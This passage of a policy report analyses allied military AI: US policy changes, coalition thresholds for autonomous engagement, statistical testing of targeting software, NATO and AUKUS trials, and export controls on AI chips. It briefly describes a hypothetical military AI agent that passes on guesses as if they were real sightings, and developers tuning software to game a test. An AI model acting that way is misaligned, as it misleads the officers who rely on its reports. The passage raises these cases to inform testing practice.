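NSPM-11 also rescinded President Biden's 2024 national security memorandum on AI and its associated guidance. *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy, summarises the Biden memorandum as a set of governance frameworks and partnerships for responsible use and international collaboration. A companion framework listed uses of AI that agencies could not adopt, including any that removed people from the decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. NSPM-11 has a shorter list of forbidden purposes, consisting of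 censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, none of which concerns the use of force. It left the replacement governance rules to a later policy, also due within 90 days.

The most novel part requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This requirement followed a dispute over contracts. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that Hegseth told the department in January to require vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Pentagon then took coercive measures against Anthropic for refusing to drop safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

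A good argument for the bar is that a crew in combat should not lose its software because a company has changed its mind. But the company may be the first to notice a dangerous flaw, and it could no longer switch the system off on its own authority. The bar protects only American forces. NATO also bought its version of Maven from an American company, but nothing in the memorandum guarantees that an ally's system will keep running.

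The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the memorandum as a way to adopt AI faster while keeping clear lines of accountability. The text supports this, since it requires testing and systems that people can control, and makes commanders answerable at every level. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) calls the memorandum a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. The privacy group EPIC says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that it took guardrails away.

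NSPM-11's only instruction about allies is that the State Department should work with them on threats from foreign AI and share intelligence findings. It doesn't mention common rules for allied weapons, but it also doesn't reject NATO's principles or lower the American threshold by itself. It emphasises who answers for a strike afterwards, while Directive 3000.09 is about the judgement people exercise beforehand. A commander can be fully accountable for an attack that no person considered in advance. The White House's description will look fair if the updated directive keeps the human judgement rule and the two reviews, but if it drops them or makes the exemptions much wider, the critics will have been right that the United States has broken with its allies.

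### NATO, Britain, Germany and Australia

An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, sets several of the allied formulas side by side. The table also includes Germany's.

| Text | Words on the human role | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Policy that binds the Pentagon |
| NATO's principles (2021, kept in the 2024 strategy) | "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and "clear human responsibility" | Principles that members agreed |
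| British JSP 936 (2024) | "appropriate human oversight" | Ministry of Defence policy |
| German coalition agreement (2021) | Rejects lethal autonomous weapons entirely outside human control | Programme of a former government |

NATO's wording is closer to one of the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI than to the American rule it resembles. Under that principle, which the directive reprints, staff should exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" in all work with AI. NATO's principle is equally broad. It covers software that orders spare parts as well as software that picks targets, and it doesn't mention force. NATO's principle of governability also requires that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The 2024 revision added plans for system testing, and a review board helps members put the principles into practice, but NATO has never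 set a threshold for when a machine may engage.

The British term "oversight" could be stricter than the American "judgment" in some cases. If a crew sends a drone into an area where jamming will cut its link, and lets it choose among the vehicles there, an American commander could argue that the judgement took place at launch. A British commander would find it harder to claim oversight of a drone that nobody can reach, unless oversight includes the planning. The wider British policy does allow for that, because it refers to "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". British lawyers could therefore probably defend the same mission if it was planned carefully enough.

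The German position is the hardest to apply today. Oktenli (discussed below) cites the 2021 coalition agreement as proof that allies disagree, because in it Germany's government promised to seek an international ban on weapons that American policy permits. But that government left office in 2025, and a coalition agreement is a political programme, not a military order. The two countries may also disagree less than it seems. A weapon that picks its own targets within an hour and an area set by an officer is not *entirely* outside human control. The two governments would disagree about a weapon without such limits, but the American directive would not easily allow one either.

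Australia adopted an AI policy for its forces in March 2026, but according to an article in The Cove, it has not yet told commanders what standard to meet. In the article's hypothetical scenario, an officer receives a target recommendation from a partner's model at 2.47 a.m. The model gives a confidence score of 0.94, and the officer has 90 seconds to decide. The officer has to ask a lawyer, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" The article says that in practice, Australian commanders follow whichever standard the partner has built into the tool. If that is right, the country that writes the software is setting its allies' thresholds, although nobody decided that it should.

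All these states accept the same basic law of war. Commanders must distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid harm to civilians that would be excessive for the military gain, and take precautions. The Cove grounds these duties in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions and customary law, though the United States has never ratified the protocol. The states differ mainly on procedure, so a strike can be lawful and still break one ally's rules.

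### How coalitions have limited force before

Allies fought together under different rules long before AI. Rules of engagement are orders that set out when, where, against whom and how forces may use force. For a NATO operation, the members agree on a common set, and each can then place tighter limits, called national caveats, on its own troops. In Afghanistan, for example, Germany kept most of its troops in the north. Commanders disliked caveats because they had to remember which units could do what, but without them some governments would have sent no troops.

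Air defenders use a simpler system of three orders. Under "weapons hold", crews fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at targets they have positively identified as hostile, and under "weapons free", at anything they have not identified as friendly. A commander can change the threshold for a whole network with one of these two-word orders. If an aircraft's transponder fails, crews under "weapons free" may fire at it unless they identify it as friendly by other means, whereas under "weapons tight" they must first positively identify it as hostile.

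Commanders also limit force by time and area. They may mark out a box on the map where aircraft can attack without further permission, or a corridor where nobody may shoot at returning aircraft. This can replace approval of each target if the commander knows what is in the box, but that knowledge goes stale. Suppose civilian vehicles enter the box at random, at an average rate of r an hour, and the weapon searches for t hours. The chance that at least one arrives during the search is

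P = 1 − e^(−rt)

If an average of two civilian vehicles an hour enter the search area, the chance that at least one enters during the search is 15% for a five-minute search, 39% for 15 minutes and 98% for two hours. The weapon may recognise the vehicles as civilian, but limiting the search time can matter more than improving the classifier. Two allies that both allow "autonomous engagement inside an approved area" may therefore run very different risks if their time limits differ.

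### One kill chain, three thresholds

These tools depend on each unit knowing its own orders and on a commander having time to match units to tasks. A shared kill chain makes both conditions harder to meet. *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question* (Oktenli, 2026) describes a coalition of three allies. One requires a person to authorise each engagement, a second lets a system engage by itself inside an approved area, and the third treats the same action as self-defence that needs no specific permission.

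Suppose Ally A's drone sees what looks like a rocket launcher preparing to fire on Ally C's troops. Ally B's software classifies it as hostile and assigns it to C's nearest battery, which can fire in 20 seconds. A's officer would need 90 seconds to check the picture.

| Ally | Part in the chain | Its rule | May the battery fire now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Drone that finds the target | A person approves each engagement | No |
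| B | Software that classifies and assigns it | The system may engage inside an approved area | Yes, while the vehicle stays inside |
| C | Battery that fires | Self-defence needs no specific permission | Yes, if an attack is imminent |

If everyone follows the rule of the state that fires, the battery launches and A learns afterwards that it helped carry out a strike its own rules forbade. Oktenli argues that nobody has decided in advance who would be responsible if the vehicle turned out to be an ambulance: the state that fired, the state whose sensors pointed to the target, or the commander who configured the network.

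He overstates this a little. C's crew always has to obey C's law and orders, so the firing state can't escape responsibility by blaming the software. Ally A could also attach a caveat to its data, as allies have long done with troops. But the caveat has to stay with the data. If the target appears on C's screen as a symbol with a confidence score, C's crew can't tell that it came from an ally who wanted an officer to look first. A chain of command may not help either. Oktenli points out that NATO's targeting procedure has a commander decide at each phase, and that allies automate the chain to move faster than this procedure allows.

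Small changes in the situation can change whether each ally's rule allows the strike. If the vehicle drives out of the approved area, B's rule no longer allows the strike but C's still may. If jamming cuts the link to A's officer, A's rule forbids the strike indefinitely. If the launcher is aiming at a fourth ally's troops, C has to decide whether defending them counts as self-defence. The battery has 20 seconds to settle questions that would take lawyers an afternoon.

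### Should the strictest rule prevail?

Oktenli proposes that each ally declare its threshold in a form that software can read before they field a shared system. The system would apply the strictest threshold by default and record which one it applied to each action. Allies would also rehearse disagreements in exercises. In the example, the battery would wait for A's officer, and the log would record that A's threshold applied.

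"Strictest" needs some tightening, because thresholds don't always form a ladder. Ally A might allow strikes anywhere if an officer approves them, while B allows them without approval but only inside the box and only until 3 p.m. Neither rule is stricter overall. The natural solution is to require every participant's consent. If P_A is the set of strikes that A's rules permit, and so on, the system may carry out only those in

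P_A ∩ P_B ∩ P_C

In this case an officer must approve the strike, and it must fall inside the box before 3 p.m. Each additional ally can shrink the set of permitted strikes but never enlarge it, and with enough allies there may be no strike that all of them permit.

The obvious objection is delay. If twelve anti-ship missiles come over the horizon 25 kilometres away at 300 metres a second, they arrive in about 83 seconds. If the software needs 5 seconds to sort them and each interceptor must launch at least 30 seconds before impact, people have 48 seconds to decide. An officer who takes 20 seconds over each missile can approve firing at only two of the twelve, so the ship is probably lost if A's rule governs the whole network.

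This example also suggests that allies should declare separate thresholds for separate tasks, with a loose one for incoming missiles and a strict one for ground targets. In less than 20 seconds, the same officer could approve fire at every track that behaves like a missile. The American exemption for supervised defensive weapons already makes a similar distinction. Waiting 90 seconds is far less dangerous with most ground targets, though a launcher about to fire falls awkwardly between the two categories.

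No government will let a partner's stricter rules stop its troops from defending themselves, so any workable rule needs an exception for self-defence. But the crew that shot down the Tornado believed it was defending itself, so this exception would lift the strict rule in the kind of case that has killed allies. It would be safer to define the exception by what sensors can measure, such as an object on course to hit the unit within a minute, and to have an operator watching who can stop the shot. Even this would not have saved the Tornado, because its flight path fitted the computer's description of a missile, so allies would still need a shared list of who is flying where.

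An enemy who knew the thresholds could attack where an officer must approve each shot, jam the link to that officer, or send more decoys than the officer can handle. Encryption would protect the file, but a patient enemy could still learn much of what it contains by timing how fast each sector responds. Paper caveats never stayed secret for long either, but rewriting one couldn't turn off a battery. Hackers who could edit the file could switch off a defence by entering a rule that nothing satisfies.

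Allied commanders will also look for ways around the rule. If A's stricter threshold applies whenever its drone is used, a planner in a hurry will use B's drone instead. A avoids responsibility for the strike but loses its influence over it, and the coalition loses the use of A's sensor. Each ally would then have reason to fear what Snyder calls abandonment by the other.

The biggest obstacle may be that governments would have to define their terms precisely. Software can't apply a word like "appropriate", which American officials have defended because it leaves room for different cases. Governments could avoid a public commitment by encoding the rules of engagement for one operation, which are usually specific and secret already.

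Oktenli's log and rehearsals are worth adopting whatever allies decide about the strictest rule. Investigators still disagree about whether a person or a machine launched the missiles at the F/A-18 in 2003, and a good log would have settled the question. The log should also record who approved the strike, how long they spent reviewing it and how old the data was. Rehearsals are inexpensive and can show whether resolving a disputed strike takes 90 seconds or 15 minutes. Applying every ally's rule also seems sensible for planned strikes on ground targets, where delay matters least and a mistake may kill the most civilians. For missile defence, allies would do better to agree on one threshold in advance.

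### The rules on paper and in use

A written rule shows what a government has told its forces to do, or what it wants others to think it has told them, but not how a tired crew will interpret a word like "appropriate". Rules of engagement are more informative than policy, but governments keep most of them secret. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that officials repeatedly refused to discuss which weapons had gone through the American review. If outsiders can't see a review, they can't tell whether it is rigorous, and allies who rely on it have to take it on trust.

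A weapon's hardware doesn't show how much control its operator keeps. Just Security describes the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril, which can reportedly find and attack targets under an operator's supervision. In a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said that an operator still makes the final decision to engage. That makes the drone semi-autonomous, but it could be autonomous under a different order, and an ally watching it fly couldn't tell which order was in force.

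The best recent evidence of what happens in practice comes from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress. It surveyed ten officials building AI weapons and tools for the Pentagon. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. Three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The office that teaches staff about the principles had filled three of its ten posts.

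The survey suggests that a ministry can publish good principles and still leave the people building its weapons unsure how to apply them. But it covered only ten officials, and some of their projects were at an early stage. It also doesn't show that anyone has broken Directive 3000.09, because the principles come from a 2021 memo and are weaker than the directive.

Even a clear rule that a person must decide may not achieve much. The Cove recounts a report by +972 Magazine that Israeli officers approved targets from an AI system called Lavender after about 20 seconds. The Israeli military called the magazine's figures baseless and said its systems help human analysts but don't replace them. If the report is accurate, a person still approved each target, and nearly all the allied texts would have allowed this. None of the phrases in the table sets a minimum review time or requires the officer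 to look at anything besides the recommendation.

The Cove suggests procedures that would make such a rule more specific. A second officer would have to agree to riskier strikes and to any strike that a partner's software recommended. The legal adviser would check whether evidence independent of the AI shows that the target is lawful, and whether Australia's own rules permit the strike, regardless of the standard the partner's tool reflects. A unit can try these procedures on its next exercise without waiting for its government to define "appropriate".

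## Trials and testing: what allies can learn before they use a shared system

### From a principle to a pass mark

NATO's members have promised that their military AI will be reliable, but engineers can't test for that until somebody has decided what the system must do, where, and how often it may fail. For example, the specification for a program that labels vehicles in drone video as military or civilian might require it to recognise ambulances in daylight from up to 2 kilometres away, and to label no more than one in 1,000 of them as military. Commanders and ministers should set that error limit, because it means deciding how much risk to ambulances they are willing to accept.

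The testers then need images that the developers did not use for training, because a program can do well on familiar pictures and badly on new ones. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that each case should also come up in the test as often as it will in real use. Suppose the program mislabels one ambulance in 10,000 in clear weather but one in 50 in fog. If 4% of the test images show fog, it makes about 0.9 mistakes per 1,000 ambulances and passes. In a Baltic winter with fog 30% of the time, the same program would make about six mistakes per 1,000.

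Good test data is scarce because enemies try to hide their newest vehicles and allies have few pictures of them. *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV*, a version of recommendations from the Washington think tank CNAS (2024), allows artificial data as a supplement. (TEVV stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation.) It also calls for new tests before every move to a different environment. A program that passed its tests in South Australia would need new ones before it flew in Latvia.

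### Why it takes 3,000 clean trials

A program that passes every trial may just have been lucky. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually rule out any failure rate that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. The highest rate they can't rule out is therefore the one that satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

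After 100 trials without a failure, the program could still fail 3% of the time. Testers need about 3,000 such trials to show that its failure rate is below one in 1,000. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes this kind of test as well established in mechanical and electrical engineering.

If one trial fails, the testers need about 4,700 trials in all, and if two fail, about 6,300. They have to choose the number in advance. If they plan 3,000 trials and continue to 4,700 only after a single failure, a bad program gets a second chance to pass, and the probability that they pass one that fails once in 1,000 times rises from 5% to nearly 8%.

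The test can also reject good programs. A program that fails once in 2,000 trials, half the failure rate the pass mark allows, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends calculating the sample size for this situation. Testers need roughly 20,000 trials, with up to 12 failures allowed, to have an 80% chance of passing the good program and no more than a 5% chance of passing one that just misses the mark.

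Developers may also tune a program to pass the test. A program that labels every vehicle civilian would never mislabel an ambulance as military, so the specification also needs to limit how many rocket launchers the program can miss.

The trials also have to be independent. Three thousand video frames may show only 30 vehicles, with 100 frames of each. If the program gets all the frames of a vehicle right or all of them wrong, the testers have run only 30 trials, and the failure rate could be as high as 10%. The formula also applies only to conditions like those in the test. An enemy will look for a paint scheme or decoy that makes the program fail every time, so allies need people who attack the system on purpose as well.

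### Pooling trials, and starting again after an update

Three allies could divide the testing. If Australia, Britain and the United States each run 1,000 trials without a failure, each country's results can show only that the failure rate is below 3 in 1,000. Together they can show that it is below 1 in 1,000, but only if they tested the same version of the software, with the same settings and sensors, in the same conditions.

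If the conditions differ, the pooled figure is only an average. A program that never fails in Australia or the United States but fails 3 times in 1,000 in Britain would still average 1 failure in 1,000. British testers would have a 5% chance of seeing no failures in their 1,000 trials, and the Australian and American trials would not reveal the problem.

An update raises a similar problem because the earlier trials tested a different program. AUKUS engineers have retrained recognition software while the drone carrying it was in the air, which leaves no time to fly 3,000 sorties before using the new version. They could test it in minutes on a bank of stored images that the developers never use for training, and fly a few missions to check that the rest of the system still works.

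This approach assumes that the software stays the same between updates. That may not be true of AI agents, which are programs that choose their own steps, use other software and remember what they have done. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and identifies eight assumptions behind them that agents weaken. In one of its hypothetical cases, an agent tracks ships across several watches and passes on guesses along with real sightings. The officer who takes over can't tell them apart, and nobody retests the agent because its version number hasn't changed.

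In another case, a new ally connects its system to a coalition's shared network and brings its own rules of engagement, secrecy rules and chain of approval. This immediately makes the list of certified systems out of date, along with the boundary that showed what each country was responsible for, though engineers might treat the change as just one more connection.

Richard and colleagues recommend making narrower claims. Allies would approve an agent for one role under stated conditions, have software check its riskiest actions against fixed rules, and measure how much its answers vary when it repeats a task. They would also give test evidence an expiry date and make somebody responsible for renewing it. The review relies on public documents and a dozen interviews and did not involve running any agents, so it is still unknown how badly the old methods fail. Expiry dates are still worth adopting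 because they take little effort to add.

### NATO's missing certificate

NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, which has one nominee from each member, first met in February 2023 and began work on a certification standard for responsible AI. The board planned to finish the standard by the end of that year, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023).

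There is no public sign that it did. *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024), a set of slides by a NATO adviser from May 2024, describes the board's aims but doesn't mention a finished standard. NATO's *Innovation and technology* page, last updated on 30 November 2026, has a detailed timeline that includes the start of the work but not its completion. NATO may have an internal version, but companies that haven't seen it can't build to it.

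The certification standard would also cover only process, according to the board's published mandate. It would check whether developers followed good procedures, so a program that passed could still mistake ambulances for launchers. NATO's own bodies would have to comply once the board issued the standard, while member states could choose whether to use it. Until then, the people running NATO's AI projects periodically assess themselves against the alliance's principles.

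In its 2024 strategy, NATO planned an alliance-wide testing network that would use test centres affiliated with DIANA, its accelerator for defence start-ups. NATO also admitted in the strategy that it needed to better understand which skilled testers and certification bodies were available. DIANA had announced in March 2024 that its network would grow from 90 to 182 test centres in 28 countries. NATO DIANA's *Test Centres* explains that companies in its programme can apply for extra money to cover the centres' fees. This funding helps a start-up improve its product, but a ministry deciding whether to trust that product needs testers who are accountable to the buyer.

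NATO has moved faster on test ranges. The Atlantic Council's *Innovation ranges* (2026) reports that the alliance has set up five pilot ranges since 2025 and that its plan for adopting new technology allows one year for testing. Companies from NATO countries and Ukraine tried out drones and defences against them during the Latvian range's first testing campaign, from 9 to 13 March 2026, according to ASDNews' *New NATO Innovation Range starts counterdrone technology testing* (2026).

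Other parts of the plan are not yet in place. NATO intends to create "standards of approval" and a marketplace of "NATO-tested" counter-drone systems, but hasn't said what a system must do to earn that label. In October 2026 DIANA and Ukraine agreed to develop and test technologies together, and NATO (2026) presented the agreement as an opening for future work. The EU is developing its own approach to testing defence AI, according to the GLOBSEC US Foundation, so a company might have to pass two sets of tests to sell one product to the 23 countries that belong to both NATO and the EU.

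### What AUKUS has published

The AUKUS partners have held joint trials of AI and autonomy every year since 2023. The first took place at Upavon in England, where the vehicles on the ground included British tanks and a former Eastern Bloc fighting vehicle. Naval Technology reported that the teams quickly updated their shared models to recognise new targets.

The second trial came closest to a test against an enemy. In South Australia in late 2023, unarmed British and American robotic vehicles stood in for missile launchers while Australian scientists attacked them with electronic warfare, lasers and interference with navigation. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS trials artificial intelligence in robotic vehicles* (2024) says the aim was to see whether the vehicles could finish their missions and stay connected. Having one ally attack another's system is a good design because developers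 tend to miss weaknesses in their own work.

Announcements can make a trial sound more advanced than it was. In 2024, drones from all three AUKUS countries flew together in an American exercise, Project Convergence. The UK government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials* describes drones that let an operator "locate, disable and destroy" targets. The Australian Department of Defence's (2024) account, published the same day, makes clear that the strikes were simulated.

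The most detailed accounts are of a three-week experiment on Salisbury Plain in March 2026. Soldiers sent as many as six drones at a time to an area. Software divided the ground among the drones, which scanned it and sent back images. People confirmed or corrected what the software had found, and engineers used their feedback to improve it. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026) reports that the first two weeks were spent on planning and preparation. In the third, the three countries took turns flying missions to test how well their systems shared data. The Australian Department of Defence (2026) adds that the experiment ended with assessed missions, so the partners presumably have scores.

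| Trial | What the partners did | What they published about performance |
|---|---|---|
| Upavon, April 2023 | Exchanged and retrained recognition models on drones in flight | It worked; no error rates |
| South Australia, late 2023 | Attacked robotic vehicles with jamming and lasers | It succeeded; no share of missions completed |
| Project Convergence, 2024 | Flew three countries' drones together to find targets | AI was meant to speed up identification; no times |
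| Talisman Sabre, July 2025 | Used AI against a mock amphibious landing | A description only |
| Maritime Big Play, late 2025 | Tried about 30 systems at sea | An attack drone struck a target; no number of attempts |
| Salisbury Plain, March 2026 | Flew swarms in assessed missions | Recognition in woodland improved; no scores |

These trials are good evidence that the three countries can exchange models and control each other's machines over long distances. During Talisman Sabre, operators in Australia controlled a large undersea drone in Britain, according to the Royal Navy's *AUKUS nations look ahead to 2026* (2026). But the published accounts don't show how often the software was wrong.

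Governments have a fair reason for secrecy, because an enemy could use a list of failures. But even the secret scores probably can't show that failures are rare. If all six drones on Salisbury Plain had flown ten missions each without a mistake, the true failure rate could still have been 5%. The organisers plan to add virtual drones to next year's experiment, which would supply many more trials, though the results will depend on how accurate the simulation is.

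### NATO's exercises and Maven

NATO's recent exercises have concentrated on defence against drones. In April 2026, about 500 people brought more than 215 systems to a Romanian range to connect sensors, command software and weapons (*NATO Tests Layered C-UAS Architecture in Romania Under Eastern Sentry*, Inside Unmanned Systems, 2026). Those systems form about 23,000 possible pairs, so a few weeks on a range can cover only a small part of what might go wrong between them.

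A later pair of events had a more useful design. According to NCIA, the agency that runs NATO's communications and software, the first event checked whether companies' products could connect securely using common standards. The best products went on to the second, Baltic Trust, where organisers assessed whether the products helped troops and commanders make decisions. This second assessment was needed because two products can exchange data perfectly and still leave an officer confused about who has identified a target.

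NATO also planned a test, by the end of 2026, that would pass targeting data from one country's sensor to another's weapon. *NATO plans first cross border sensor-to-shooter test* (Rozouvan, 2026) quotes a British brigadier who hoped it would be the first NATO event to do so. The US Army's Dynamic Front exercise linked allied networks for similar purposes in February, but the NATO test would use the alliance's own system on its eastern flank.

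Maven is the largest AI system NATO has adopted for its headquarters. The alliance completed the purchase on 25 March 2025, according to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). The software has since reached full technical capability and received full security accreditation. The programme director said staff may now use it for everything, including real missions, according to Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (2026).

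Accreditation means that Maven may run on NATO's classified network. It doesn't measure whether the software recommends the right targets or warns staff about old intelligence, as some American staff reportedly expected their own version to do before the strike on the school in Minab. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre says that NATO tested Maven extensively, but its announcement gives no error rates and describes only one use, an exercise in which the software automated parts of the script and the mock enemy's responses.

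Maven can also use different AI models, including ones from the French company Mistral and the American company Meta. For testing purposes, each change of model produces a different system. So does another country's purchase of its own version, as Poland made in November 2026 (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*). NATO's tests would help Poland only to the extent that Poland's version and data match NATO's.

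The supplier, Palantir, says that neither it nor the US government can switch off NATO's Maven, according to *Palantir versichert Europa* (Seyfferth, 2026), though the German armed forces still do not use the software. NATO could test Palantir's promise fairly easily by cutting the system off from the company for a month during an exercise and seeing what stopped working.

### Would one ally accept another's results?

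No public NATO or AUKUS agreement seems to require one ally to accept another's tests of an AI system. NATO members already inspect factories on each other's behalf and accept the results, so a Dutch buyer doesn't need to send its own inspectors to Italy. But a factory inspector checks that a product matches the contract, which is easier than establishing whether a program will recognise an ambulance in fog.

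An ally that receives test results needs to know which software version and settings the testers used, what conditions they tested in, how many trials failed and what counted as a failure. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes organising this evidence around explicit claims and attaching supporting material, from the origin of the training data to cyber security reports. A Norwegian officer could then accept an American claim about how the system performs in daylight, reject the claim about how it performs in snow, and retest only the second.

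Repeating a random sample of a partner's trials would catch careless testing but probably not a cover-up. Suppose a partner reports that all 3,000 of its trials succeeded when three failed. An ally that repeats 300 of them at random has only a 27% chance of including at least one of the three. It would do better to run those 300 trials under conditions that its partner didn't test.

Secrecy rules make joint testing harder. NATO has about 2,000 standards and five levels of classification, from unclassified to top secret, according to one of its officials in The Strategist's *Ukraine shows AI changing how coalitions fight* (2026). A test report can be more sensitive than the program itself because it lists the program's failures. An ally could keep its test images to itself, run a partner's program on them and send back only a score. But if the program failed, the partner wouldn't know why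 and couldn't fix it.

The three AUKUS countries have gone further and share training data. An American official told the Australian Department of Defence in 2024 that the coalition was stronger because it no longer trained its systems only on American operational data. But if all three countries train and test on the same images, their systems will have the same blind spots, so each country should keep some test images to itself.

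### Incident reports

Civil aviation shows how countries can learn from each other's accidents. Under international rules, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries that designed and built the aircraft may take part. The investigation is meant to prevent another crash, not to assign blame. Since the 1970s, American pilots have also been able to report near misses in confidence to a system that NASA runs for the aviation regulator. NATO has its own agreement on investigating military aircraft accidents that involve more than one member.

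Allies don't appear to have a similar reporting system for military AI, although they may exchange some reports in secret. *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* suggests that governments agree on which incidents deserve an investigation, whether outsiders may take part, and what classified information they may see. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls on states to develop common practices for auditing, reporting and reviewing operations afterwards. The UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) has rehearsed the response to an incident in a tabletop exercise, which it discusses in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026).

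Small allies would gain the most from sharing reports of near misses. Suppose crews across the alliance use the same program 20,000 times a year, and it causes a near miss once in 2,000 uses. The alliance would see ten near misses a year, but a country that used the program 500 times a year would see one every four years on average, and might well blame it on a tired operator. A useful report could leave out the place and the mission and still give the software version, the conditions, what the crew saw and what they did. Crews will send in few reports if they expect punishment.

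### Machines that cooperate and commanders who disagree

A serious criticism of these trials is that they mostly test whether machines can work together, not the harder problem of what happens when commanders disagree. In most published scenarios, every participant wants to find the same targets. No published scenario includes an ally that refuses to let its sensor data support a strike, or two officers who interpret the same picture differently.

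The criticism is a little too broad. The British Army says that getting the three countries to agree on rules for the drone swarms was a key part of the Salisbury Plain experiment, and Baltic Trust assessed support for commanders' decisions. But if the countries settle their disagreements before take-off, the experiment can't show what happens when a new one comes up in flight.

Organisers could create disagreements on purpose. They might tell one country's officer to forbid a strike without warning the battery that will fire, or show two headquarters different evidence about the same vehicle. Observers would count how often a battery fired without the consent it needed, how often it held fire while a real launcher escaped, and how long each dispute took. Even five disputes might reveal that nobody knew whom to call, but exercises are too short for the thousands needed to show that unauthorised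 shots are rare. If 60 disputes produced no unauthorised shot, the true failure rate could still be as high as 5%.

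## Trade, battlefield and intrusion data: does joint denial keep AI from adversaries?

Allies can test and repair their own military AI but not an adversary's, so they try to make the adversary's harder to build. They restrict sales of advanced chips, chipmaking machines and drone parts, and try to stop rivals from copying their models. They also expose hackers and propagandists who use AI. Smugglers and spies hide what they do, so most figures on this activity are partly guesswork.

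### Chips and the machines that make them

Companies train large AI models on thousands of specialised chips, mostly designed by the American company Nvidia. In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, restricted sales to China of the best chips and of the machines needed to make them. Older controls followed lists that many countries had agreed by consensus, under arrangements such as Wassenaar. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* points out that this time the United States acted alone and then had to persuade its allies to follow.

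The United States needed its allies most for chipmaking machines. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* puts the US share of the value added in that industry at 41% in 2024, and the shares of Europe and Japan at 24% each. One country can deny China a machine only if no one else makes a substitute. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, so the Netherlands can keep those from China by itself. American and Japanese companies compete to sell several other tools. Denying China these tools follows Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule, because China can buy from whichever ally is most permissive.

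The Netherlands criticised the American restrictions in 2023. But by the end of that year it was limiting exports of ASML's advanced machines, and it has since tightened those limits, according to Stan (2026) in *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*. Japan also began controlling 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in 2023. The United States later rewarded such alignment. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* describes exemptions from some American rules for countries that adopt similar ones.

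In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have created a worldwide licensing system for chips that sorted countries into tiers, and it would have controlled the weights of some advanced closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. In May 2025, after protests from companies and allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

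American policy has since moved toward both looser and tighter controls. In January 2026 BIS revised its licensing policy, making it possible again to sell China Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip one generation behind the best. IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes that month's developments as mixed signals, because Congress was meanwhile discussing how to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad, which was legal in most cases.

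BIS restricted them in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, and formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the details. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that analysts use as a yardstick, scores 15,832, so the threshold is

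12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

A Chinese company might try renting 700 H100s in each of ten countries. If it linked the sites to train one large model, they would probably count as a single data centre and need a licence. It could still use them separately for smaller jobs, such as running a finished model.

BIS also began to require licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because it thought chips sent there were likely to be diverted to China. Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt. A Singaporean cloud company may therefore need a licence when an American competitor in Singapore doesn't, and this unequal treatment could make Singapore less willing to help the United States catch smugglers.

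### How many chips get through

In October 2023, CNAS (2023) forecast that Chinese buyers could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year if they tried. By 2025 it thought the trade had grown well beyond that. Its *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. They used simple tricks, such as labelling shipments as tea or toys.

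CNAS reached this figure by simulating two smuggling routes many times with different assumptions. In one, shell companies buy small quantities of chips from resellers and send them on. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company outside China, buy large quantities directly from manufacturers, and divert some of them. The median estimate was that smuggled chips provided 10% of the AI training computing power China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1% to 40%.

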